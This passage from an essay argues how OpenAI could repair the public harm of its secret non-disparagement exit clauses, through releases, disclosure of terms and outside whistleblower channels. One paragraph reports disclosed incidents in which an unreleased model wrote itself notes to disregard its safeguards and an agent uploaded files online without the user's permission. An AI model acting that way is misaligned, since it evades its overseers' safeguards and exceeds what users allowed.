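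If OpenAI's clause did wrong the public, cash compensation would make little sense for most people, who can't point to an injury. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker argues in *Moral Repair* (2006) that repairing a wrong largely means restoring trust and shared standards, and that the wrongdoer must accept responsibility towards the people wronged. A company that paid or threatened people to stop them from warning the public took away a safeguard. It should restore that safeguard as far as it can, and admit openly that it took it away.

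A company that has used such a clause should begin by releasing everyone who signed it. OpenAI did most of this in May 2024, within a week of Vox's first report, which was quick for a large company. Its refusal to release people with mutual clauses is harder to defend. OpenAI could have released them from their promise not to criticise it and still kept its own promise not to criticise them. If it didn't want former executives attacking it when it couldn't answer back, it could have let them raise safety concerns only, as Anthropic said it would do with its old agreements.

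OpenAI could also have exempted information about serious risks from the remaining non-disclosure duties, while requiring people to leave out technical details that aren't needed for the warning.

Publishing the terms would correct a different harm, the false reassurance that outsiders could take from former employees' silence while the clause was secret. The public read the exit papers only because somebody gave them to Vox. OpenAI has still not said how many people signed or how many remain bound, though it could do so without naming anyone. If it announced, say, that 300 people had signed and 12 were still bound, readers could judge how much to infer from former employees' silence.

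OpenAI apologised in a statement that week, saying it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". But the apology accompanied a message to its staff, and Altman's own post was about whether their equity was safe. Neither seems to have acknowledged that people outside the company might have had a complaint.

Telling the public what the clause kept from it is harder. OpenAI can't publish warnings it never heard, and some managers may not know there were any, but the company could have asked. A company could write to everyone who signed and invite them to tell an independent person about any risk to others that they would otherwise have made public. That person could remove trade secrets and private details and publish the rest. Most people would presumably have nothing to report, which would also be useful to know, since a "no" from someone who is free to answer is much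 better evidence than silence. If anyone described a danger that still existed, the company would owe an immediate warning to whoever could do something about it.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have done anything like this, though it has since volunteered some unflattering facts about its models. It disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in the autumn of 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal safeguards. In another, an agent had uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. OpenAI deserves some credit for these disclosures, but it chose what to include. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety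 incidents.

Repair should also include a way for staff to take concerns outside the company, because someone who has seen her employer threaten people into silence has little reason to trust a hotline that it runs. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, describes how staff can report problems internally, including anonymously, forbids retaliation, and confirms that they may go to government agencies. Publishing it was an improvement, because outsiders can now check what the company has promised and employees can quote it. But the policy doesn't offer general protection to someone who takes confidential safety information to an independent researcher or the press. California's SB 53 has since required every large developer to have an anonymous internal process, so that part of the policy is now close to the state's legal minimum.

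The dismissal of the three safety researchers in 2026 made the lack of a clear outside channel more serious. OpenAI told CBS News that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Even if that is true, their former colleagues still need to know which procedure would have let them speak to an outside evaluator, and OpenAI could publish that without discussing anyone's case. Its contracts with outside safety assessors might also help, provided staff can approach the assessors directly and the assessors can publish their conclusions.

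On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on new models in place until independent oversight exists. Altman has no legal duty to do what they ask.

A contract could create one. OpenAI could promise all employees, in the same kind of paperwork that once put their shares at risk, that they may take serious safety concerns to a named outside body. It could also give that body the right to enforce the promise, much as the daughter can enforce the contract to repair her roof. The body could then enforce the promise even if an employee later became afraid to speak or accepted a large payment to give up her own rights under it.
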